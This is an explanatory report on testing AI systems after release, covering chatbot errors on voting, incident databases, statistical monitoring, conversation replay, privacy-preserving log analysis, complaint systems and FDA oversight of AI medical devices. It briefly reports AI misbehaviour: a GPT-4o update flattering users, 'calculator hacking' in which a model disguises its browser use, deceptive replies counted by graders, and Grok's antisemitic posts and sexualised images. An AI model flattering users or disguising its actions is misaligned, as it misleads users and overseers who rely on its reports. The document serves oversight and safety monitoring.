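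De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that companies add to their public products. Meta objected to the same method after a 2024 study, reported by VOA, in which researchers judged 51% of chatbot answers inaccurate. The objection is reasonable, since Claude's website shows voters a banner linking to a nonpartisan information service. But a banner doesn't correct the answer beside it. Muse Spark, the only chatbot the team tested in its public version, also had the lowest score in English, at 61%.

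OpenAI announced on 20 October, two weeks before election day, that voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was live in ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Such partnerships did not prevent serious errors when the Washington Post tested six chatbots and published the results that month. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that the chatbots wrote for addresses across the country. The chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district in 48% of cases. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Such errors often came from websites that appeared to contain AI-written text.

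A pre-release test with known answers would have shown that the chatbots were weak on voting rules, but it could not have caught mistakes caused by a later court ruling or by a website that appeared in October. To catch those, someone has to repeat the questions while people are using the product.

### What incident databases can count

These cases became public because millions of people could see the failure, because a family went to court, or because researchers looked for it. Databases of AI incidents depend on the same kinds of publicity. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, groups news reports and other public accounts by incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

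The monitor's entry on the sexualised images, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers about 3 million images, so a simple count of entries would give it the same weight as a single wrongful arrest. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", also calls all 3 million images non-consensual. But the sample behind the estimate sorted images by whether they were sexualised, and an image alone can't show whether its subject agreed. The OECD cautions that entries do not represent its official views.

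Changes in news coverage also distort trends in the database. Suppose 1,000 people suffer a harm in one year and journalists report 2% of the cases, which gives 20 entries. If the harm falls to 800 cases the next year but journalists report 5% of them, the database gains 40 entries, twice as many as the year before, even though fewer people were harmed.

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, which also requires the number of times people used the system. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. OpenAI could publish its 0.15% figure because it knows how many people use ChatGPT, and de la Fuente and colleagues could calculate error rates because they chose the questions. Wrong voting answers would rarely appear in a news-based database, because a voter who misses a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was wrong, and few will contact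 a reporter.

Testers can still use a database to confirm that a kind of failure has happened, and can turn an entry into a new test. But the same bias affects any list of famous cases. If the failures described here look common and easy to test for, that is partly because rare or private failures seldom make the news.

### Do quick withdrawals make a legal duty unnecessary?

Opponents of legal duties can point out that xAI disabled Grok's replies after 16 hours and that OpenAI began to withdraw its update on the fifth day, both without waiting for a regulator. A regulator could hardly have investigated either fault and issued an order that quickly. OpenAI also published an unusually frank account of its mistakes.

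But both faults were public and embarrassing, so the companies had their own reasons to act fast. Those reasons were weaker in the other cases. Many X users wanted the sexualised images, and the restrictions came only after what the OECD entry calls "widespread harm and public outcry". Chatbots kept answering questions about voting through October, months after the June test had found errors. The conversations in the Raine case were private, so other users could not report the problem.

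A quick withdrawal also doesn't prevent the next failure. xAI made voluntary promises in May 2025, and the antisemitic posts followed in July. OpenAI may well be sincere in promising to block a launch over a model's bad behaviour, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has ever done so.

The Grok images are also a problem for supporters of legal duties, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess its risks, and the reports it filed left Grok out. In early December 2026, almost a year after the flood of images began, Vergnolle was still waiting for the European Commission to finish its investigation. She doubts that new provisions would be better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

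## How is a released AI system tested?

Public complaints helped alert OpenAI that a GPT-4o update was flattering users and xAI that Grok was posting antisemitic content. To find less obvious failures, a developer or hospital needs its own routine for deciding in advance what counts as a failure, introducing new versions cautiously, continuing to measure them while people use them, and withdrawing them if necessary.

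### Choosing a measure and a threshold

Nobody can measure everything a chatbot does, so Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues start from "critical user journeys", a product designer's term for the steps a particular person takes towards a goal. The main danger they see is a missed warning sign when a member of the public types symptoms into a chatbot, and invented or missing facts when a doctor uses AI to draft a discharge summary. The same model may therefore need a different test for each journey. They also score usefulness separately from accuracy and safety, because patients can't act on a correct answer they don't understand.

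The tester also needs a threshold for action. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to set one for each product according to its clinical risk. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, turn such a threshold into a formal test. Let M₀ be the system's performance before release, M₁ its performance afterwards, and τ the largest drop that the people responsible would accept. The tester then decides between two hypotheses:

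H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (the drop is acceptable)

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the drop is too large)

The tester raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under H₀. Suppose a system that reads scans was 94% accurate before release, and the hospital would tolerate a drop of two points. An accuracy of 91% in one week could easily be due to luck if the system read only 100 scans. If it read 10,000, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the hospital should act.

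Dolin and colleagues call a method "statistically valid" if its users know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses a real decline in a model's performance. Their position paper covers models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and leaves out language models. The same logic works for a chatbot, but performance is harder to define when a question has many acceptable answers.

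Fixing definitions before seeing any results helps prevent a company from narrowing what counts as a harmful reply once the numbers look bad. Williams and colleagues wrote instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, froze them, and used the same ones before and after release. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked for thresholds that would trigger a review, and that one said it was unclear what anyone planned to do after finding an anomaly.

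### Shadow runs and small releases

In a silent trial, or shadow run, the new version answers copies of live requests, but users don't see its answers. The developer can then compare it with the old version without exposing anyone to a new fault. In a canary release, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas, a small share of users get the new version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI agents that write software, recommends gathering evidence from both kinds of test before giving a new method for assigning work more control over live tasks.

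The canary is necessary because people react to a system, and a shadow run cannot show their reactions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that when a company changes which model handles a task, reviewers may check the work differently and colleagues may submit other kinds of tasks. The developer should choose the canary users at random and compare them with other users during the same days. If it compares this week's users with last week's, the effects of an election or a school holiday could be mistaken for a fault in the model.

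A small release is only as good as its measure, as OpenAI found after counting users' approval of the GPT-4o update.

### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model rewrites the last answer in recent conversations, can also check an update to a system already in use. Williams and colleagues count known faults and have an automated auditor look for unfamiliar ones. They calculate that this audit would have revealed calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser to do sums and disguises it, before the release of GPT-5.1. They tested this retrospectively on one fairly common fault, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer ones.

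*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a version for agents called "mock replay". The software gives a new model the recorded tool results from an old investigation, then compares its observations, inferences and final verdict with the old model's. A developer can do this with 50 saved investigations and see how often the verdicts agree, without touching a live system. Agreement does not prove that either verdict was right. If the new model tries to run a search that the old one never ran, the records contain no result for it.

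Records of past traffic also leave out some of the hardest cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that these records omit tasks that operators diverted by hand or rejected before they entered the queue. It recommends setting aside data from a later period during development, then checking whether the results still hold on that data.

Outsiders can replay conversations too. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who had agreed to share them. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three OpenAI models. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold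 to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside researchers can therefore roughly check a chatbot without the company's logs, but Williams and colleagues did not test this on agents.

### Repeating fixed tests after each update

Asking each version of a model the same set of questions gives a cleaner comparison between them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results in 2025 and promised to keep updating it, while its system cards described each model at launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists supplements for later updates, including October 2026 changes to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI chooses and runs these tests itself.

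Testers should compare answers question by question as well as total scores. Suppose a chatbot answers 190 of the hospital pharmacist's 200 medicine questions correctly in May and 184 in June. If six answers went from right to wrong and none improved, chance is an unlikely explanation, because if answers were as likely to improve as to get worse, all six changes would be for the worse only one time in 64. If 16 answers got worse and ten improved, the total would also fall by six, but a result at least that bad would happen by luck about one time in six. The pharmacist should also ask each question several times, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

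Fixed tests become less useful over time. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that test questions can end up in a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memorized answers rather than medical reasoning. Keeping some questions private reduces this problem. The pharmacist also has to revise the answers when medical advice changes and add questions when patients start using the chatbot for something new.

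### Looking for drift

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift in the data a model receives:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, for example when a hospital begins to treat older patients.
- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, as when flu cases rise in winter.
- Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, as when new medical guidelines replace old ones.

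The chatbots' outdated answers about voting resemble concept drift, because a court ruling can change the right answer to the same question.

A tester can look for changes in the inputs without knowing any correct answers. Measuring accuracy requires those answers, which Dolin and colleagues describe as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They therefore suggest that a hospital first look for a shift in the data. If the shift is statistically significant, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a threshold, τ. It then looks for the patients most affected, because a good average can hide a serious decline in one group.

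This order makes sense for a model that stays the same while its patients change. A chatbot built on a rented language model can also get worse because the model's developer has updated it, even if patients ask the same questions. To detect this, a tester can ask the chatbot the same question many times and sort the answers into categories. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes comparing each category's share of the answers over time. One measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

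Suppose the hospital chatbot refers a patient to a pharmacist in 90% of its answers to a dosing question, names a dose in 8% and refuses in 2%. A month later, the shares are 80%, 17% and 3%. They have changed by 10, 9 and 1 points, so the distance is 10 points. The tester should compare each month with both the launch version and the previous month. A shift of two points a month might never trigger an alarm but could add up to 24 points in a year. The distance does not show whether the answers improved, so somebody still has to read them.

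Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs an independent test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) mentions a remedy called confidence sequences, which are ranges of plausible values that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. These ranges are wider than ordinary ones, so the hospital needs more data before it can raise an alarm.

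Conversations may also depend on one another. A user who finds a way around a safeguard will probably use it again, so a hundred harmful replies could come from one person. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for methods that account for this dependence, and for alarms that lead to an audit or human review.

### How many replies someone has to check

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate when a test finds no failures. It takes far more data to show that a low rate has risen. Suppose a chatbot gives 2 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, and its operator wants to know if an update has doubled the rate to 4. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. For rates this low, the number of conversations to review in each period is approximately:

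n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.0002 and p₂ = 0.0004, n is about 93,000 conversations per period. The operator should expect about 19 harmful replies in the first period and, if the rate has doubled, 37 in the second. With only 10,000 conversations per period, those numbers fall to two and four, and the second period would have four or more about one time in seven even if the rate had not changed.

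A service with 100 million daily conversations collects 93,000 in under two minutes, but reading them at a minute each would take about 1,550 hours. A small service has too little traffic to collect that many quickly. At the pace of its first 129 days, jAImes, the German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, would need about 16 years to collect the 93,000 conversations for one period.

An automatic detector can do most of the screening for harmful replies, but most of its flags may be wrong. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 200 of a million replies are harmful, it catches 180 of them and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,800 harmless ones. Only 180 of the roughly 1,180 flags, about 15%, are right.

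The number of flags is also a poor measure of change. If the harmful rate doubled, flags would rise by only 15%, from 1,180 to 1,360 per million, because most would still be false. People need to read the flagged replies and count the harmful ones. This is manageable because the detector could screen about 103,000 conversations per period and pass on only 120 to 140. If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would give the same 80% chance of noticing a doubling as reading 93,000 conversations by hand.

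The saving depends on the detector continuing to catch 90% of harmful replies, and an update might produce harmful replies of a kind it doesn't recognise. So people also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, as the neurologists who reviewed jAImes did. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend checking AI graders against expert judgment and, preferably, using a grader from a different model family.

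### Analysing logs while protecting privacy

Detectors only find problems that somebody has thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic searches for unexpected patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. One model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few users or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

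Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. Anthropic also used Clio to find weaknesses in its harm detectors, which had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters but often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

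When Anthropic looks for misuse, it relaxes the protections by keeping the small groups, skipping the final privacy check and allowing a few authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts. Using this approach, it found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken its rules. But Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot identify rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse.

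Clio's privacy rests on tests and several overlapping filters, with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) deals with ways to extract private information from such summaries. A Google system described by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy. In its basic form, it requires that for any two sets of conversations D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any possible set of results S:

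P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single conversation. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one conversation could raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania to study image creation with its Nano Banana tool without viewing individual images or conversations. The guarantee unavoidably limits safety work, because if no single conversation can noticeably change the results, one catastrophic conversation can't show up in them.

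### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers have mostly had to rely on the summaries that companies publish. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations to fill this gap.

Anthropic began to allow some outside research on its usage data in 2026. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per team and returned only group descriptions and counts. In *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic says it believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

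The teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic still had a great deal of control. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that it chose teams it already knew and trusted, paid for the analyses and checked the description of every group of conversations before sharing it. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of these groups, which contained about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. The studies also left out business customers, so they can't show how Claude behaves in a hospital's chatbot.

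Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent up to two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, however, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size. Anthropic also warned researchers that these methods can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude to find a fault in every conversation, it will name one even where it behaved well, so they should always allow the answer "nothing notable".

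### Turning complaints into a signal

Users and independent experts often notice failures that logs don't reveal. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a standing system in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI product, an organisation analyses the reports together, and certain results lead to action. They know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

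Dai and colleagues' main model is VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccine side effects. A single report proves little, because people also fall ill by coincidence after a vaccination, so officials look for side effects that appear more often than expected. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the US consumer finance bureau's complaint database, which passes each complaint to a bank for a reply. Researchers have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from them.

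A tester can turn scattered complaints into evidence with a sequential test, which is updated after every report. Suppose people over 80 make up 10% of the hospital chatbot's users, and the hospital wants to know if they account for more than their share of complaints about confusing doses, perhaps as much as 20%. The hospital starts with a score of 1. Each complaint from someone over 80 multiplies the score by 0.2/0.1, or 2, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The hospital investigates if the score ever reaches 20. If complaints arrive in proportion to users, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the hospital keeps counting.

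If four of the first 40 complaints came from people over 80, the score would be about 0.2. If ten did, it would be about 30, enough for an investigation. This calculation assumes that people over 80 complain as readily as others. If they were twice as likely to report the same problem, they would account for about 18% of complaints even if the system served them equally well, and ten out of 40 would be weak evidence that it served them worse. To account for this, an algorithm that Dai and others published in 2025 uses an explicit assumption about how much reporting rates can differ. Organised campaigns can also flood a reporting system with complaints, and many people who are harmed never report it.

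Who runs the tests affects what can be done with the results. A developer can see its own logs and correct the model, but it can also ignore the reports. A hospital can change its guidance to staff and pressure its supplier. An outside group can publicise the results or sue, although Dai and colleagues note that many such projects depend on grants and eventually disappear. Mozilla, for example, collected data from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

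Researchers also report individual flaws, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard. Some companies pay for these reports, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page mentions several channels for them. A developer can often confirm and fix such a flaw from one good report, without statistics. The difficulty is knowing where to send it. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. They also cite research that found no central body for receiving reports of AI flaws. If several companies rent the same model for their products, a report to one company may never reach the others.

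### Restricting, rolling back and notifying

An alarm should start an investigation, but the operator may have to limit the damage before it knows the cause. It can switch off one feature, block a type of request, or send certain conversations to a person. Automating such decisions is risky. If an operator banned every user flagged by the detector in the earlier calculation, about 85% of the bans would be mistakes. At Anthropic, authorised staff review suspicious accounts, and the company does not ban anyone on the basis of Clio's groups alone.

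A rollback restores the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is a sensible response when problems begin soon after an update, provided the old version is still available and is safer than the new one. A hospital that rents a model may find that the developer has retired the old version. A rollback also won't fix a problem that both versions share. Dai and colleagues make this point about people who developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, since many of those cases began before the GPT-4o update.

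The operator also has to tell the people affected, other organisations that use the same model and, where the law requires it, the authorities. Telling the people affected can conflict with privacy, since the operator of an anonymous service such as jAImes cannot contact its users. Dai and colleagues suggest publishing the problem and the fix, and contacting the people who reported it. The operator can then add the failed conversation to the fixed test as a new question, so that a later update doesn't bring the fault back unnoticed.

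### The obstacles NIST recorded

Many organisations would struggle to follow this routine. Rao and colleagues found that participants in the NIST workshops lacked agreed methods and were often unsure what to monitor. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and few organisations have reliable sets of correct answers to check a live system against. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem in managing risks from frontier models more broadly, which they say lacks a stable scientific consensus.

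Privacy and poor information sharing limit what testers can see. A developer often doesn't know how its customers use a model, and its customers don't know how it handles their data. Contracts and privacy law can prevent either side from sharing logs. Even a report without names can reveal someone's identity through times and other details. Staff may also put work questions to a chatbot through their personal accounts, where their employers can't see them.

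Participants also cited cost and competitive pressure. Agents that work on long tasks are expensive to monitor, and organisations struggle to hire people who can do it. One participant described waiting months for approval of a field study. Another said developers had no reason to build monitoring tools unless customers would pay for them. Companies have few incentives to report incidents. A company that monitors its products thoroughly will discover more failures than a careless competitor, and may look worse if it publishes them.

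The sources for these obstacles are workshop notes and a literature review, which do not show how common each obstacle is or how much monitoring costs. Some obstacles look easier to overcome than others. Standard definitions and better detectors would make monitoring cheaper, but wouldn't give a company a reason to publish bad results.

Open-weight models are harder still, because nobody can recall the copies or observe the ones that people run privately. Anyone can download the original and run the same questions on an unchanged copy for years, which makes one kind of testing easy. Companies that host copies can also monitor their own customers. But users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and participants warned that people can use altered models to create child sexual abuse material, which many organisations aren't looking for.

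## What have checks after release achieved in medicine, driving and hiring?

Chatbot developers run most tests of their released products voluntarily. In some other fields, US law requires checks after release. Manufacturers must report serious problems with medical devices, carmakers must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and employers in New York City must publish yearly audits of some AI hiring tools. These rules have been in force long enough to compare their results.

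### How AI medical devices reach patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it does a medical job, such as marking a suspected stroke on a brain scan. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None appeared to use generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

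Most of these devices took the 510(k) route, which is meant for products of moderate risk. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA compares the two products' intended use, technology and performance test results. It seldom requires a clinical trial on this route, though it requires clinical evidence for high-risk devices. A company could therefore run its stroke software on 500 stored scans and compare its results with an older program's. That can show that the software recognises strokes, but not that patients recover better when doctors use it.

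Few companies that make AI medical devices do more testing than they have to. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and for three of the 1,059 in radiology. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies these devices, told MedTech Dive that clinical studies are "not required, and so people don't do it".

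### Do devices without clinical evidence fail more often?

Lee, Kramer, Dai and colleagues matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. Their 2025 paper, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reported that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3%. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one recall event, for a total of 182. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them.

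About 43% of the recall events came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. That figure probably exaggerates how early the faults appear, because the FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently, and a two-year-old device can't yet have had a recall in its fourth year. The study's survival analysis accounts for this by counting each device only for as long as it has been on the market. The risk is still highest in the first year, when an estimated 3.4% of devices have a recall, compared with another 3.1% in the next two years together and 1.7% in the two years after that.

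Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. They did not adjust for whether the AI was a standalone program or built into a machine, which seems to matter a great deal.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did make that adjustment in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs, but a recall of an AI-enabled scanner may have nothing to do with its AI.

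In the raw figures, this study also found fewer recalls among devices with a clinical study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%) or those whose documents lacked this information (7.2%). Most of this difference disappeared after adjustment. Devices with missing information then had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 and so is compatible with no effect.

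| Factor in the study by Ren and colleagues | Recall rate compared with reference group | 95% interval | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 times | 1.92 to 10.66 | No |
| Safety notice in Europe only | 4.28 times | 1.01 to 13.10 | No, but barely |
| Reports of problems with how people used the device | 3.33 times | 0.97 to 10.71 | Yes |
| Reports in both the US and Europe | 2.77 times | 0.87 to 14.28 | Yes |
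| Radiology device | 1.52 times | 0.84 to 5.20 | Yes |
| Information on clinical study missing | 1.39 times | 0.84 to 3.52 | Yes |

Ren and colleagues describe all of these as associated with more recalls because they used a lower threshold, accepting any factor that had at least an 80% probability of raising the risk in their model. Their method also deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero, a sensible precaution with only 43 recalled devices and dozens of factors. For a typical device with no safety reports, the model estimates a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if the device had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The ranges around those estimates overlap almost completely.

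Both studies link missing clinical trials to recalls, but neither shows how much of that link is due to the missing trials themselves. A company that skips trials may also be careless in other ways, or may make the kind of machine that breaks more often. Neither study can show that requiring a trial would have prevented a given recall.

### Recalls as evidence

A recall shows that a device reached patients with a fault that earlier checks had missed. It also shows that somebody noticed a problem, traced it to the device and acted. The number of recalls therefore depends both on how many devices are faulty and on how well people detect the faults.

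A manufacturer can look safer than a competitor on its recall record alone while leaving more faulty products in use. Suppose one manufacturer sells 100 kinds of device, of which ten are faulty, and its complaints department catches eight of them. Another sells 100 kinds, of which 20 are faulty, but catches only four. The second has half as many recalls, but 16 of its faulty products are still in use, compared with two of the first's.

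The same problem affects a striking result in the study by Lee and colleagues. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But listed companies may also sell more units and run larger complaints departments, which would give them more chances to find a fault. The study can't separate these explanations.

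The danger can also continue after a recall. Of the 182 recall events, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. Dai has suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the manufacturer still has no public clinical data or proof that the device works in real use.

### What the FDA's safety reports leave out

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

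Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but in their own breakdown the four largest product types add up to only 82%, which is still a high concentration. They warn against treating the two products as the worst on the market, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

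None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Reports on other devices had smaller gaps. Two reports concerned deaths, and both described the death as unrelated to the device.

The form also suits broken hardware better than a model whose performance is declining. If software misses slightly more tumours after a hospital buys a new scanner, the problem may not look like a malfunction in any single patient's case. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's categories do not fit such a decline well, or a model that works well on average but badly for one group of patients. Detecting either requires measurement across many patients, and few manufacturers have publicly committed to it. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 62 of 692 public summaries (9%) of AI health tools registered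 with the FDA contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, though some companies may have had plans that they did not publish.

Even so, the reports contain some useful information. Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. Part of that link is circular, because a European safety notice often announces the same repair as a US recall. Searching both sources would also have given no warning about those 22 devices, which were just over half of all the recalled devices.

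### How new drugs compare

Drugs usually go through clinical trials before approval, but regulators still find many problems later. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They found that 71 of them (32%) had a safety event after approval. The events were three withdrawals, 59 safety communications and 61 new boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind. In most cases the FDA told doctors more about a drug's risks and left it on sale.

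The share is higher for some drugs that the FDA approves on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) later had a safety action, half of them within about two years. Most of these actions were new warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

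The 6.3% recall rate does not show that AI devices are five times safer than drugs. Downing and colleagues followed their drugs for a median of almost 12 years, while many AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two. It also takes less to prompt a new warning than a recall, and the recall study excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls. The drug figures do show that later checks find many problems even after clinical trials, and most AI devices start with less evidence than those trials provide.

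### What the FDA tightened and relaxed

An AI device can change much more often than a pacemaker, and a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for each significant change. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", in which it lists the planned changes and explains how it will test them. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

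For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke software on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. The company could then release that version without another submission if it found 94%, but not if it found 90%. Such a plan makes updates cheaper and sets a test for each one, but it does not by itself show whether an unchanged model has become less accurate.

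The FDA asked for advice on that problem in September 2025. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that manufacturers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed tests, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measurements hospitals and companies use, what prompts them to investigate and how they respond when performance falls. It proposed no new duties. Congress separately told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after release.

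In April 2026 the FDA refused to give up checks on some radiology software before release in exchange for promises to monitor it afterwards. The company Harrison.ai had asked for an exemption from 510(k) review for programs that assess possible cancers, analyse images or flag urgent scans, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification*. The ACR, a professional body for radiologists, explained in its response that developers would in return monitor their products and tell users more about them.

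The FDA refused to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review, partly because monitoring after release has limits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency also doubted that an earlier clearance proves a company's competence. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the FDA pointed manufacturers to change control plans instead. The refusal seems reasonable, given the weaknesses of the MAUDE reports.

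The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's updated guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors as "somewhat deregulatory". The guidance also affects checks after release, because the duty to report injuries does not apply to products that fall outside the definition of a medical device.

The FDA is considering a trade for generative AI similar to the one it refused in radiology. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper in August on risk, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. In it, the agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Generative AI arguably warrants different treatment, because a developer can test a program that finds lung nodules on thousands of stored scans, but nobody can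 list everything that patients might say to a medical chatbot. The trade works only if the monitoring is effective, though, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that some of the proposed controls may need new legislation. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and can sell new models without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate cars once they are on sale and seek a recall. So for information about automated driving, the agency at first depended heavily on news reports, complaints and what companies chose to tell it.

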